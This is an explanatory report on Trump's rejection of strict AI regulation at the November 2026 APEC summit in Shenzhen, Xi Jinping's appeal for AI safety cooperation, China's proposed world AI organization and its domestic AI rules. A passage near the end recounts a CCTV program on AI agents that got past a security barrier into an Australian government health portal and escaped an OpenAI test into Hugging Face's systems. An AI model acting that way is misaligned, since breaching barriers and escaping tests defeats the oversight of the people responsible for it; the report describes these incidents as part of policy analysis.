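# Trump's rejection of strict AI regulation at the APEC summit in Shenzhen, November 2026

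## The Shenzhen summit and the terms used there

On 19 November 2026, US President Donald Trump told a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, a city in southern China, that the United States opposes regulation that would control or stifle artificial intelligence (AI). He also said that AI has "bad elements" that need careful management. That afternoon, Chinese President Xi Jinping met him separately and urged the two countries to work together on AI safety. Trump's position matters beyond the summit because most leading AI companies are American, and his administration was already arguing with US states, members of Congress and foreign governments over who may set rules for them.

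### How APEC works

The Shenzhen summit was a meeting of leaders from the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum (APEC), a group of 21 economies around the Pacific that includes the United States, China, Japan and Russia. The members call themselves economies rather than countries, which lets Hong Kong and Taiwan take part. APEC began in 1989 to ease trade and investment, and its leaders have met nearly every year since 1993. The Shenzhen meeting, on 18 and 19 November, was the 33rd, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

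APEC operates through voluntary commitments and consensus, as the Indian news agency IANS explained in *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). One leader's remarks do not amount to an agreement among the members, who issue a joint text only if none of them objects. Each member decides how to carry out what they agree, and APEC has no court or penalty for a member that does nothing. In 2018, in Papua New Guinea, the leaders failed to issue a joint declaration for the first time because the United States and China could not agree on wording about trade.

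Any APEC member, including the United States, can therefore keep a sentence about AI out of a declaration by objecting to it. But the United States cannot use APEC to stop other members, such as Canada or South Korea, from passing their own AI laws.

The speech also did not change American law. A president makes policy by signing bills, issuing executive orders (instructions to federal agencies) or having those agencies write rules. IANS noted that the remarks circulating that day named no new executive action, no bill and no particular rule to be withdrawn. A speech creates no legal duty that anyone could violate or sue to enforce, but it can still have effects because companies and officials pay attention to where a president stands.

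### The day in Shenzhen time

Trump landed on 18 November, and Xi greeted him on the tarmac, according to The Straits Times' *Xi welcomes Trump to China ahead of summit with Putin* (2026). The plenary, where all the leaders meet together, followed the next morning. ABC News' live blog of the trip, in the version headed *Trump praises 'my friend' Xi ahead of trilateral meeting* (2026), has the leaders' group photo at 10:13 pm and the report of Trump rejecting AI regulation at 10:33 pm, both Eastern Standard Time on 18 November. Shenzhen is 13 hours ahead of Washington in winter, so Trump had spoken by 11:33 am on the 19th.

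The time difference also explains why American outlets date the speech to 18 November and Asian outlets date the same speech to the 19th. CBS News last updated its story, *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting with Putin*, at 10:50 pm Eastern time on the 18th.

Trump met Xi in the afternoon and held separate talks with Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, before all three men met. *APEC Summit LIVE* (Mithun MK and Fathima Zahra H, 2026) reports that Trump opened the three-way meeting by mentioning a "long discussion" about Ukraine that he and Putin had already had that day.

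The three-way meeting seems to have started about two hours late. Agence France-Presse had expected it at 2:30 pm Shenzhen time, according to EconoTimes' *Xi to Meet Trump and Putin in First Three-Way Summit in Shenzhen* (2026), but The National's *Trump, Putin and Xi hold unprecedented trilateral meeting in China* (2026) reported at 4:46 pm that the leaders had arrived at the venue. The Russian news agency TASS put the meeting's length at 90 minutes, and it was over by 6:11 pm. Later entries in the ABC blog *Xi says China-US-Russia meeting was 'fruitful'* (2026) record that Trump left China that evening.

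AI was a small part of the summit. PBS News' *3 takeaways from Trump, Xi and Putin's historic summit* (2026) pointed out that the leaders of the United States, China and Russia had never sat down together before. Many in Europe feared that the three leaders would settle Ukraine's future without Ukraine. Trump's speech covered trade agreements and the American economy as well as AI.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen for the third time in 2026. They had held talks in Beijing on 14 May, during a state visit by Trump that China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs described in *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). Xi then visited Washington for three days in late September, less than eight weeks before the Shenzhen summit. During that visit, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents.

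Shortly before the summit, the Republicans lost both houses of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November. They still held their majorities on the day of Trump's speech, but once the new members take their seats in January 2027, any federal AI law he wants will need Democratic votes. Walker (2026) reported in *Trump wants to rebrand AI as "super intelligence"* that Trump's advisers had warned before the election that public distrust of AI could hurt Republican candidates. The loss of Congress alone does not show whether it did.

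### "Super intelligence"

In Shenzhen, Trump called AI "super intelligence", or "SI", a name he had made official two months earlier.

In *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?*, Hendrix (2026) traces Trump's dislike of the word "artificial" to July 2025, when Trump launched his administration's AI Action Plan and complained that he could not stand the name. In December 2025 he tried out "supreme intelligence" while signing an order against state AI laws. On 19 September 2026 he asked his followers on Truth Social, his social network, to choose among "superior", "extreme" and "supreme".

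Walker reported that "superior intelligence" won at least one of Trump's polls, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, described a poll in which "super" beat "superior" with 65% of more than 50,000 votes. Trump ran more than one poll, so both reports may be right.

Trump announced the change of term in his speech to the United Nations General Assembly on 22 September. He complained that "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake" and said that from then on all US documents, and he hoped the world's, would use "super" instead. A State Department official passed the instruction on to American diplomats. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, used the new term at the UN the next day.

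A week later, on 29 September, Trump signed an executive order on the subject (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Executive agencies must now write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their letters, websites, reports and policy papers, and may no longer acknowledge the old term where the order applies. Stanciuc explained that existing rules, contracts and grants keep their wording. Statutes also keep theirs, since only Congress can amend them.

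The order renamed artificial intelligence "SI" but kept its existing definition in US law. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes that definition, which covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives set by people. This is broad enough to include email spam filters and the software banks use to score loan applicants. Kratsios had 60 days, until 28 November, to draft a new definition for Congress. When Trump spoke in Shenzhen, SI still formally meant the same thing as AI.

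Outside the administration, "superintelligence", usually written as one word without capitals, has the much narrower meaning of a hypothetical intellect beyond human abilities. AI developers differ on the details, but Guy Zidkia, the head of mylo AI, gave Giella a typical definition, intelligence that "surpasses the best human minds across virtually every field". Walker pointed out on the day of the UN speech that the word already had this meaning. The White House did not immediately respond when Axios, which carried the story, asked about it.

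In early December, Senator Bernie Sanders called on Congress to ban superintelligence, using the word in its usual sense of machines that far outstrip people. His ban would not affect spam filters or loan software, but a ban on SI as the executive order defines it would outlaw both. When Trump opposed anything that would "control and stifle SI" in Shenzhen, he was therefore talking about rules for AI in general. He did not address whether governments should ban superintelligence in the usual sense.

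Trump's own meaning is less clear. On 4 December, shortly before calling the new name "much more accurate", he said the technology "might be too super" at times, which sounds closer to the ordinary sense than to the one in his order.

His motives are also debatable. The order's stated reason is that today's systems far exceed what people imagined when the term "artificial intelligence" came into use. (The computer scientist John McCarthy used it in a 1955 proposal for a research workshop.) Hendrix suspects that Trump wants to project dominance, and cites his remark that "Whoever wins Super Intelligence wins." Walker points to the timing, amid protests against data centers and worry about jobs. These explanations are compatible. Trump had also said for more than a year that he disliked the word "artificial", and that simple dislike may be much of his motive.

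Trump's allies quickly adopted the name. Elon Musk said he would rename SpaceX's AI unit, SpaceXAI, to SpaceXSI. On 13 November, with every flight in the United States grounded, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin corrected a reporter who had asked about an AI error: "We call it 'SI' around here, remember." But California's governor, Gavin Newsom, ordered state agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence", and Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, predicted that the next Congress would do the same except when referring to a model at or near real superintelligence. Even federal agencies use the name inconsistently. Giella found a State Department page that introduces a program on "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times.

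After the Washington summit in September, the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. China's texts from November give this claim little support. At the plenary, Xi spoke of "artificial intelligence (AI)". China's official account of the afternoon meeting, available from the Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone as *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), uses "super intelligence" when reporting Trump's remarks and "AI" when reporting Xi's. Chinese officials appear willing to repeat Trump's term as a courtesy when reporting what he said, but this falls well short of adopting it themselves.

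### Readouts, pool reports and rules

That Chinese text is a readout, a government's own published account of a meeting. Diplomats write readouts afterwards, usually in paraphrase, and do not need the other side's approval. A readout is good evidence of what a government wants the public to know it said, weaker evidence of what the other side said, and weaker still of what the two sides agreed.

The terms also changed as others reported them. The Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's text includes the sentence about keeping AI under human control in the paragraph reporting Xi's words, and Trump's paragraph has nothing similar. Mithun MK and Fathima Zahra H, summarizing Xinhua's version the same evening, described it as a "shared intent" of both sides, so a reader who saw only their summary would think Trump had agreed to it.

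Trump's words at the plenary reached the public through the press pool, a small group of reporters who attend a president's events and send notes to the rest of the press. IANS, for example, took its quotations from White House pool reports. Pool notes are quick and generally reliable for short quotations, but they contain only selected passages of a speech. Outlets that print the same quotation may all be relying on one reporter's notes.

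The dispute over AI rules is largely about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A model at the frontier one year is ordinary the next, so some laws set a fixed threshold, such as the amount of computation used in training. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), Trump's executive order of June 2026, has a section titled "Secure Frontier Model Deployment". The order predates the change of name and still says "AI".

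Rules for such models can be binding or voluntary. A binding rule creates a legal duty. A company that breaks a statute may face a fine or a court order, and a state that breaks a treaty violates international law, even if no one can force it to comply. A voluntary commitment lasts only as long as the party that made it wants to keep it. APEC's commitments are voluntary, and so are the safety promises that AI companies publish about their own models, unless a law turns those promises into duties. Politicians often call limits on AI "guardrails", a word that can refer to either kind of rule.

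The difference between voluntary and compulsory checks can be smaller than it sounds. A company may submit to a voluntary government check because it expects a compulsory one if it refuses, or because it needs something else from that government, such as an export license.

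## What Trump said and how it was reported

Reporters quoted enough of Trump's speech to reconstruct his remarks on AI almost sentence by sentence, but they disagree about one adjective. Some report that he opposed "globalist" regulation of AI, and others that he opposed "robust" regulation. The two words refer to different sets of laws.

### The passage on AI

*Trump, 80, Rambles in Error-Filled Speech to World Leaders* (Adams, 2026) has the fullest English quotations. It appeared in the Daily Beast, an openly anti-Trump American news site, but its quotations closely match the Spanish ones in *Trump rechaza cualquier "regulación globalista" sobre la IA* (Europa Press, 2026), a news agency report published before noon Shenzhen time.

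Trump began by saying that the United States was proud to lead the world in super intelligence, which he called "the greatest technological transformation since the Industrial Revolution". He then paused and, by Adams's account, departed from his prepared text to remark that this was an amazing thing to say but seemed to be true. "Americans invented, we just invented SI," he said, adding that it was bringing "extraordinary prosperity and growth" to people everywhere.

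Trump then spoke about risk, saying he did not want to "destroy the tremendous potential" of AI but that "we have to watch it", be careful and "cherish it". He called AI "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", which he said would take great care to manage.

Trump then rejected regulation. Adams quotes him as saying, "we oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle ...". Trump finished by promising, "we won't allow that to happen, frankly."

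Accounts differ on where in the speech this passage fell. Adams writes that Trump complained about inflation first and then digressed into AI, while the Turkish state news agency reports that he opened with AI, in Anadolu Ajansı's *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026). *川普APEC峰會演講 強調美續促亞太和平、繁榮 還談到管理「不好的因素」* (楊, 2026), a report for the Taiwanese site Newtalk, places AI between remarks on America's history as a Pacific power and the economic figures. That order seems the most likely, since Europa Press also places the economy after AI.

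Trump had probably planned the passage. The sentence about leadership is too polished for an aside, and he had made nearly the same comparison two days earlier, according to РИА Новости's *Трамп назвал искусственный интеллект главной возможностью роста экономики* (2026). He said then that AI might bring the fastest economic leap since the Industrial Revolution.

In the published quotations, Trump announced no new action and did not name any treaty, international body, state law or country whose rules he had in mind. He also did not say what the bad elements are, so listeners could have thought of lost jobs, cyberattacks or the electricity that data centers use. It is also unclear who should manage them. 楊 took "we" to mean every government in the room, but Trump may have meant only his own. Still, he conceded more in Shenzhen than he had in September, when, as Adams recalls, he accused Democrats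 of an "AI Hoax".

### Trump's claims about AI

Trump's claim that the United States leads the world in AI is fair, since most of the leading companies are American. His comparison of AI with the Industrial Revolution is partly a forecast. For it to hold, AI would have to bring more change than electric power, the car or the computer, which all came after the first factories.

Trump seems to have offered no evidence that AI is already making people around the world richer. He boasted of a 21% rise in American investment in new equipment, some of it probably for data centers. But Europa Press reports that he credited the country's good economic figures to tax cuts, deregulation and trade deals. At least one of those figures was wrong. He said inflation had been below 2% for the last three months, but Adams points out that the most recent rate, for September, was 3.7%.

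The claim that Americans invented AI is half true. Adams answers it with Alan Turing, the British mathematician who asked whether machines can think in a 1950 paper, "Computing Machinery and Intelligence". The paper, written before the field had a name, proposed a test for machine intelligence and the idea of building a machine that learns as a child does, though Turing did not build such a machine. Americans have a strong claim to have founded AI as a field of research. The workshop John McCarthy proposed took place at Dartmouth College in 1956, and around the same time Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw wrote a program that proved theorems in logic. A few years later, at an American laboratory, Frank Rosenblatt built an early neural network, a system that learns from examples by adjusting the connections between simple units.

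Today's systems descend mainly from neural networks, which have a more international history. In Japan, around 1980, Kunihiko Fukushima developed an important design for recognizing images. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and two students at the University of Toronto built an image-recognition network that led much of the field to adopt neural networks. In 2017 Google researchers, several of them from outside the United States, published the transformer, the design behind most current language models. Japan and Canada are both APEC members, so Trump was claiming sole credit in front of two countries that had contributed.

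When Trump said "we just invented SI," he was probably talking about the technology and misspoke, since he linked SI to prosperity and growth. The statement would be accurate if he meant the name "SI," which he had invented two months before.

### "Globalist" or "robust"

CBS News, like Adams, gives the adjective as "globalist", and Europa Press and Anadolu Ajansı use the same word in Spanish and Turkish. IANS gives it as "robust", as does *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026), a Bloomberg story that the Indian newspaper Business Standard republished. 楊, relying on a report in the Epoch Times, writes 嚴格監管 ("strict regulation"). 정's *트럼프 "AI 위험은 관리하되 성장 막는 규제는 반대"* (2026), on the Korean site inews24, paraphrases the sentence without an adjective.

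| Outlet or author | Kind of regulation Trump opposed | What else he opposed |
|---|---|---|
| Adams | "globalist" | anything to "control or stifle" SI |
| Europa Press | "globalista" (globalist) | anything to control or stifle SI |
| Anadolu Ajansı | "küreselci" (globalist) | any attempt to control or suppress SI |
| Business Standard | "robust" | anything to "control and stifle" SI |
| IANS | "robust" | anything to "control and stifle" SI |
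| 楊 | "嚴格" (strict) | measures that might control or stifle SI |
| 정 | regulation that shrinks the AI industry | nothing further |

These look like versions of one sentence, because the wording around the adjective is nearly the same in each, and each is followed by the same promise not to allow it. An official transcript or a full video would show which word Trump used, but neither was easy to find in early December 2026, so any conclusion about the word is an inference.

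"Strict" (嚴格) is probably a translation of "robust". Robust regulation is strong and thorough, and 嚴格 is a natural Chinese word for that, but it would be a strange choice for "globalist". If 嚴格 does translate "robust", the Chinese version is not a third account of what Trump said.

Counting outlets does not help much with the other two words, "globalist" and "robust", because news organizations copy and translate one another. But the versions with "globalist" also have "control or stifle", while those with "robust" have "control and stifle". This suggests two separate transcriptions, with several outlets relying on each. IANS credited the press pool, so "robust" may come from one reporter's notes.

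The transcription with "globalist" seems to be the better one. It is longer, and it keeps Trump's stumble over who invented AI, which a reporter taking quick notes would probably have tidied up or left out. Adams also describes a pause, which suggests somebody worked from a recording. CBS News may have transcribed the speech separately, since it has "so" after "bad elements" where the others have "and".

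The word also fits Trump's earlier remarks. In his UN speech in September, he called international control of AI a "globalist scheme", according to CNA's *Trump renames AI "super intelligence," rejects international oversight* (2026). People normally use "robust" for regulation they approve of, while opponents tend to prefer "burdensome" or "heavy-handed". "Robust" sounds enough like the other word that a reporter listening to a fast or indistinct speaker could mistake one for the other.

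Trump probably said "globalist", though there is a case for "robust". Bloomberg's reporters are careful, and if they transcribed the sentence themselves, two organizations heard "robust". A listener who knew Trump's vocabulary could also have heard "globalist" because they expected it.

### Which rules he was rejecting

Trump uses "globalist" as an insult for people and institutions he accuses of putting international interests above American ones. Globalist regulation would therefore mean rules that governments make by treaty or through bodies such as the United Nations. A California law or an act of Congress would not count, however strict it was.

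"Robust" describes how strong a rule is, regardless of who makes it. Opposing robust regulation would mean opposing a demanding state or federal law, but perhaps not a vague, nonbinding UN declaration. 정's paraphrase suggests another test, whether a rule harms the industry, which is usually what people disagree about when they debate regulation.

A national law in another country, such as Canada or South Korea, is harder to classify. It is not international, but Trump might call it globalist because it can bind American companies that do business there. He was speaking to customers as well as lawmakers. 楊 lists several AI projects in APEC members that involve American suppliers, including a $37 million contract with the Philippine defense department and a data center in Brunei that could buy about $1 billion of American goods and services. Strict local rules could hinder such sales.

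The second half of the sentence makes the difference between the two adjectives less clear. Trump also opposed "anything" that would control or stifle SI, and that phrase isn't explicitly limited to international rules. Lawyers often read a catch-all phrase as covering only things of the same kind as the examples before it. A ban on "cars, trucks and other vehicles" in a park need not cover a child's tricycle. Read that way, "anything" means other international measures. But Trump was giving a speech, and he may have meant the phrase as broadly as it sounds.

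Trump cannot have meant it quite literally, though, because he had just asked for the bad elements of AI to be managed, which means controlling at least some of what people do with it.

Trump was speaking to foreign leaders, which supports the narrower reading that he meant international rules. Foreign leaders can agree on international rules for AI, but they have no say over California's. His promise not to "allow" regulation also fits international rules fairly well, since the United States can block a text at APEC and stay out of a treaty. Even so, he promised more than he could deliver, because other countries can sign a treaty without the United States. At home, he can veto a bill, but two-thirds of each house of Congress can override him, and he cannot repeal a state law on his own.

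Other evidence supports the broader reading. Trump said that "we" did not want to do anything to destroy AI's potential, and anything Americans might do surely includes passing American laws. His administration was campaigning against state AI laws at the time. *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reported that he had promised there to encourage AI rather than rein it in.

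The choice of adjective matters most for what Trump said about bad elements. If he was rejecting only international rules, the passage is coherent, because he was saying that each country should deal with the risks itself, and its own laws could be as strict as it liked. If he was rejecting all strong regulation, governments would have to manage the bad elements "very" carefully with only weak rules and voluntary promises. Some people defend that position, usually by arguing that AI changes too fast for detailed laws or that companies have their own reasons to be careful. Trump seems to have made neither argument in Shenzhen.

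So he was most likely rejecting international rules above all, though his words were loose enough to include the American laws he also dislikes. Someone who read only the "robust" version could easily mistake his warning to foreign governments for an announcement about American law.

### The first reports

Bloomberg's story, in Business Standard, contrasted the speech with new American limits on Chinese companies' access to advanced chips. Trump's government was adding controls on AI while he argued against them, but the two policies are compatible if his aim is to help American companies stay ahead of Chinese ones. The chip limits restrict who can use the technology, and in Shenzhen he objected to rules that would hold back its development.

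정's headline included both parts of Trump's position, managing the risks of AI and opposing rules that block its growth. 楊's mentioned only managing "bad elements". By contrast, a picture caption in Adams's article described Trump as dismissing concerns about AI, although the text quotes him conceding that there are some. 凤凰网's *特朗普说中国令人惊叹* ("Trump says China is amazing", 2026), published on the Chinese site Phoenix, carried a summary by the state broadcaster CCTV that focused on Trump's compliments to his hosts.

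Trump rejected strict AI regulation hours before Xi appealed to him to cooperate on safety, so he was not replying to Xi. Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) paired the two statements and described the men as setting out contrasting approaches "at talks in Shenzhen", which makes it sound as though they had argued the point in person.

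## What Xi Jinping asked for

On the morning of 19 November, Xi urged the APEC leaders to use more AI. That afternoon, according to China's account, he told Trump that their countries should work together against AI's dangers. The familiar contrast between Trump, who opposes AI rules, and Xi, who wants them, is based only on the afternoon remarks.

### The morning speech

Xi chaired the plenary. He probably spoke before Trump, since the Chinese text of his speech was online by 10:25 am, about an hour before the first reports of Trump's remarks. The speech, which Xinhua released in English as *Remarks by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the 33rd APEC Economic Leaders' Meeting* (2026), proposes four "pillars" for the region: trade, connectivity, innovation and development. AI comes under innovation and gets two sentences, in which Xi calls AI and the digital economy "the engines of innovation-driven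 growth" and asks members to "encourage the broad application of AI" and modernize their industries. He also wants better digital infrastructure and easier movement of data across borders.

Xi promised $20 million for APEC's practical work but did not set any of it aside for AI. China will also open a research center in Shenzhen and set up bodies for cooperation on digital technology, cross-border data, clean energy and small businesses.

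Xi did not mention AI safety. In the complete Chinese text, the word for safety or security (安全) appears twice, once about data flows and once about energy and food. He did ask members to harmonize their "policies and regulations", but in a passage about payments and supply chains. He also did not mention the international AI organization he had promoted to the same forum a year earlier. The day before, in his *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at the APEC CEO Summit* (2026), he had praised the region's large AI models and called for closer cooperation to turn them into economic growth.

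Xi spent only two sentences on AI, though IANS wrote that he put it at the center of his economic message. From the plenary alone, Trump would have seemed more worried about AI than Xi, because he at least said that it has "bad elements".

Xi left the risks out and kept them for a smaller meeting, perhaps because he was the host. APEC needs consensus for a joint text, and a public argument with Trump over AI rules could have made consensus harder to reach. Or he may have thought of APEC as a place to discuss trade.

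### The afternoon appeal

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, posted a version of the country's readout of the afternoon meeting that has one sentence from Xi on AI. Xi told Trump, in English translation, that China and the United States "should strengthen communication and coordination, guard against AI safety risks" and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". The sentence is the last of nine in a paragraph that also covers Taiwan, trade, drugs, the return of illegal migrants and telephone fraud.

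The phrase "AI safety risks" could equally be translated as "AI security risks", the wording in EconoTimes's *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), because Chinese uses 安全 for both safety and security. English-speaking AI researchers usually distinguish safety, which means preventing harm that a system does by accident or on its own initiative, from security, which means protection against hackers, spies and hostile states. Xi's mention of human control suggests that he meant safety, but he may well have meant security too.

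According to the same readout, Trump wanted closer cooperation in farm products, energy, "super intelligence" and other fields. He appears to have discussed AI as an area for trade, while Xi wanted it kept in check. But the readout is China's paraphrase, and Trump may have said more about the risks than Chinese officials published. Their paragraph on what the two sides agreed does not mention AI.

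Xi had made this appeal before, using the same Chinese words about human control in a speech in Shanghai in July. At the White House on 24 September, he told Trump that the two countries should maintain human control over AI and work together against its misuse, according to Xinhua's *Xi says China, U.S. have more reasons to cooperate than compete* (2026). Stan (2026) used the phrase as the headline of a report on those talks, *'Always under human control'*.

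Xi had already backed a narrower form of human control in Lima in November 2024, when he and Joe Biden, then the US president, agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment is fairly precise, because it rules out a machine that can order a launch. "AI under human control" is much vaguer. It could mean that people can switch a system off, that someone must approve its important actions, or only that its developer can retrain it when it misbehaves. These are very different demands. For example, people could switch off an AI agent that works alone for a day, but it might take important actions that nobody approved.

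The readout does not define the phrase. Xi came closest to explaining it in July, when he listed it as the aim of laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency response. These are all measures that governments and companies take around an AI system, and he did not describe how the system itself should work.

### A world organization for AI

The appeal to Trump is part of a larger Chinese project, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Premier Li Qiang proposed it on 26 July 2025 at the opening of Shanghai's annual World AI Conference. Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025* (2025) reported that China already had Shanghai in mind for the headquarters.

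Xi first spoke about the plan himself at the APEC summit in Gyeongju, South Korea, on 1 November 2025. According to Reuters' *China's Xi pushes for global AI body at APEC*, he told the leaders that the organization could set governance rules and help make AI a "public good for the international community". Trump had met Xi in South Korea but flew home before the leaders' meeting.

In July 2026 Xi opened the Shanghai conference in person for the first time. His speech, published in English by Xinhua as *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), is the fullest public statement of what he wants from other countries. He asked them to encourage open-source AI, which developers release for others to use and modify, and to help poorer countries catch up. He wanted the United Nations to play an important role, and he called for a global framework of rules and technical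 standards "at an early date". He also urged governments to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, a phrase China often uses to complain about American restrictions on its technology companies.

Near the end of the Chinese text of his speech, Xi said that the faster AI develops, the more precisely governments must judge how far to regulate it and the more promptly they must improve their measures against loss of control. He didn't argue for the strictest possible regulation, and a government could cite his statement to defend either adding a rule or removing a clumsy one.

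On 16 July, the day before Xi spoke, twenty-nine countries signed the agreement to establish WAICO. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) describes the future WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization and names Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia among its founders. Stan, in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026), adds Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, and counts 10 African and 12 Asian members. Neither report names any member of the European Union or the G7, the group of large rich democracies, as a founder.

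Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan, Vietnam, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica also signed on 30 and 31 July, according to the state broadcaster CCTV. That brought the total to 37 countries. At least five of them (China, Russia, Indonesia, Brunei and Vietnam) are among APEC's 21 members. The United States, which opposes international bodies that would regulate AI, has not joined.

Three days after the first signing, Xinhua described WAICO's planned work in *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* ("The World AI Cooperation Organization will focus on three areas of work", 2026). WAICO will give priority to helping developing countries use AI, through training, joint research and exchanges between officials. It will also match countries that need AI technology with those that can supply it, and support the UN's efforts on global AI governance. Most of this work is about spreading AI, much like Xi's plenary speech. Reducing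 AI's risks gets less attention, although the agreement's stated aims include making AI safe.

It is unclear whether WAICO had begun work by the time of the Shenzhen summit. Xi told the Shanghai conference that it "has come into being", but Xinhua wrote two days later that China and the other founders still had to get it running. Many treaties take effect only after enough signatories have ratified them.

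It is also unclear how far WAICO could bind its members. Xinhua reported that the agreement covers the organization's purposes, principles, functions, structure, membership and decision-making. Members presumably have to follow the agreed procedures. But Xinhua called WAICO a platform for exchange and cooperation, and said joining would not place "unnecessary" constraints on countries' AI development, which leaves room for constraints considered necessary. Xinhua did not mention any power to inspect AI companies, fine them or overrule national law, and it would have led with such a power if the agreement had created one.

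WAICO is probably much weaker than the "global body to govern artificial intelligence" that Reuters described in 2025. Trump may have had it in mind when he rejected "globalist regulation", but so far it regulates nothing. It could still have influence without binding rules. The technical standards issued by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, are mostly voluntary, but manufacturers follow many of them so that their equipment works with everyone else's. If WAICO's members adopt Chinese models, train their officials in China and copy Chinese standards, China will shape how they use AI.

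Xi has already offered some of the training. In Shanghai he promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI courses over five years and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries. He also promised AI cooperation centers with six regional groups, including the African Union and the Arab League.

### What "safety" means inside China

At home, China already has the kind of regulation that Trump says he will not allow. Its main rules for chatbots and other systems that generate text, images or video took effect in August 2023. Before a company offers the public a service that could influence public opinion, it must assess the service's security and register its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. Chinese officials call this "filing", but regulators test the model and can delay its release, so for a large public chatbot the process works much like licensing. Hundreds of services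 have completed it.

Much of what regulators look for is political. The 2023 rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the political system or harms national unity. They also forbid discrimination, obscenity and false information, and protect privacy and intellectual property.

A 2024 technical standard explains how to test for all this and lists 31 risks, from political content to the theft of trade secrets. The company prepares one set of questions that its model should refuse to answer and another that it should answer. The model has to refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Without the second requirement, a company could pass with a chatbot that refused to discuss anything.

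Since September 2025 China has also required labels on AI-generated material. People must be able to see or hear one label, and the file must contain a hidden one that software can read. Online platforms must check for these labels and warn users. The rules address deception and fraud, which also worry other governments, and the European Union has passed its own labeling rules.

China regulates frontier risks much less strictly. A national safety framework, which Chinese standards officials revised in September 2025, warns that people could lose control of advanced AI or use it to make weapons, but companies do not have to follow it. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state in general terms to monitoring AI risks. As of the end of 2025, no Chinese law specifically required a developer to check whether a new model could deceive its operators, copy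 itself or help someone build a biological weapon.

The 2023 rules also exempt systems that a company develops or uses without offering them to the Chinese public. This exemption makes sense if the main worry is what millions of people read, but less so if it is loss of control, because a developer could lose control of a powerful model in its own laboratory, months before any customer sees it.

In Shanghai, Xi described China's AI rules only in general terms. He said China keeps improving its laws and ethical principles so that the "fine steed of AI gallops with both speed and stability".

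In Chinese law, AI safety has mostly meant controlling the content AI systems produce for the public. China already has a register of AI services, people who test them and the power to delay a release, and it could apply all three to frontier risks fairly quickly. But few of its current rules could be carried over into an agreement with the United States, where the constitution would prevent the government from enforcing political values on chatbots. Any agreement would have to be based on China's rules on loss of control and dangerous misuse, which are its least developed.

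### Xi's motives

Xi may be worried about losing control of AI. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argued in 2024 that this concern had spread from China's scientists to its political leaders. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leaders, that AI brings unprecedented risks, and he called for the same monitoring, early warning and emergency response that he later recommended in Shanghai. He had less reason to feign concern to his own colleagues than to foreigners, although Xinhua published his remarks.

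In October 2026, *World Weekly*, a program on the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV, spent much of an episode on AI systems that had exceeded their instructions. It described how in June an OpenAI agent looking for medical data met a security barrier and broke into an Australian government health portal. It also covered agents that escaped from an OpenAI test in July and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source models. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, told viewers that the Americans and Soviets had cooperated to prevent nuclear war, and that no country today wants AI to take over.

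The program is weaker evidence than it looks, because the companies in those incidents were American. Its producers may have feared AI or just enjoyed seeing American companies embarrassed. Still, the Communist Party has an obvious reason to fear AI that nobody controls. The government already checks chatbots for disloyal answers, so it would probably worry about systems that ignore their operators.

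Others see a Chinese bid to write the world's AI rules. Reuters presented WAICO as a counter to the United States, and the Trump administration's July 2025 AI plan called for resisting Chinese influence in international bodies. The evidence for this view is fairly strong. China proposed WAICO, will host it and recruited most of its founders from developing countries, where Chinese companies hope to sell technology. In his Shanghai speech, Xi asked governments to coordinate their rules and technical standards, which tend to favor whoever drafts them.

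A desire to look like the leader of global AI governance explains what Xi did in Shanghai better than what he did in Shenzhen. If that was his main aim, the Shenzhen plenary was the ideal place to pursue it. Trump had just come to China to hear him, the other leaders were in the room, and WAICO finally had members he could point to. But Xi didn't mention WAICO. He instead raised human control in a meeting with Trump, where he could not win over any third country, though the readout reached the public within hours.

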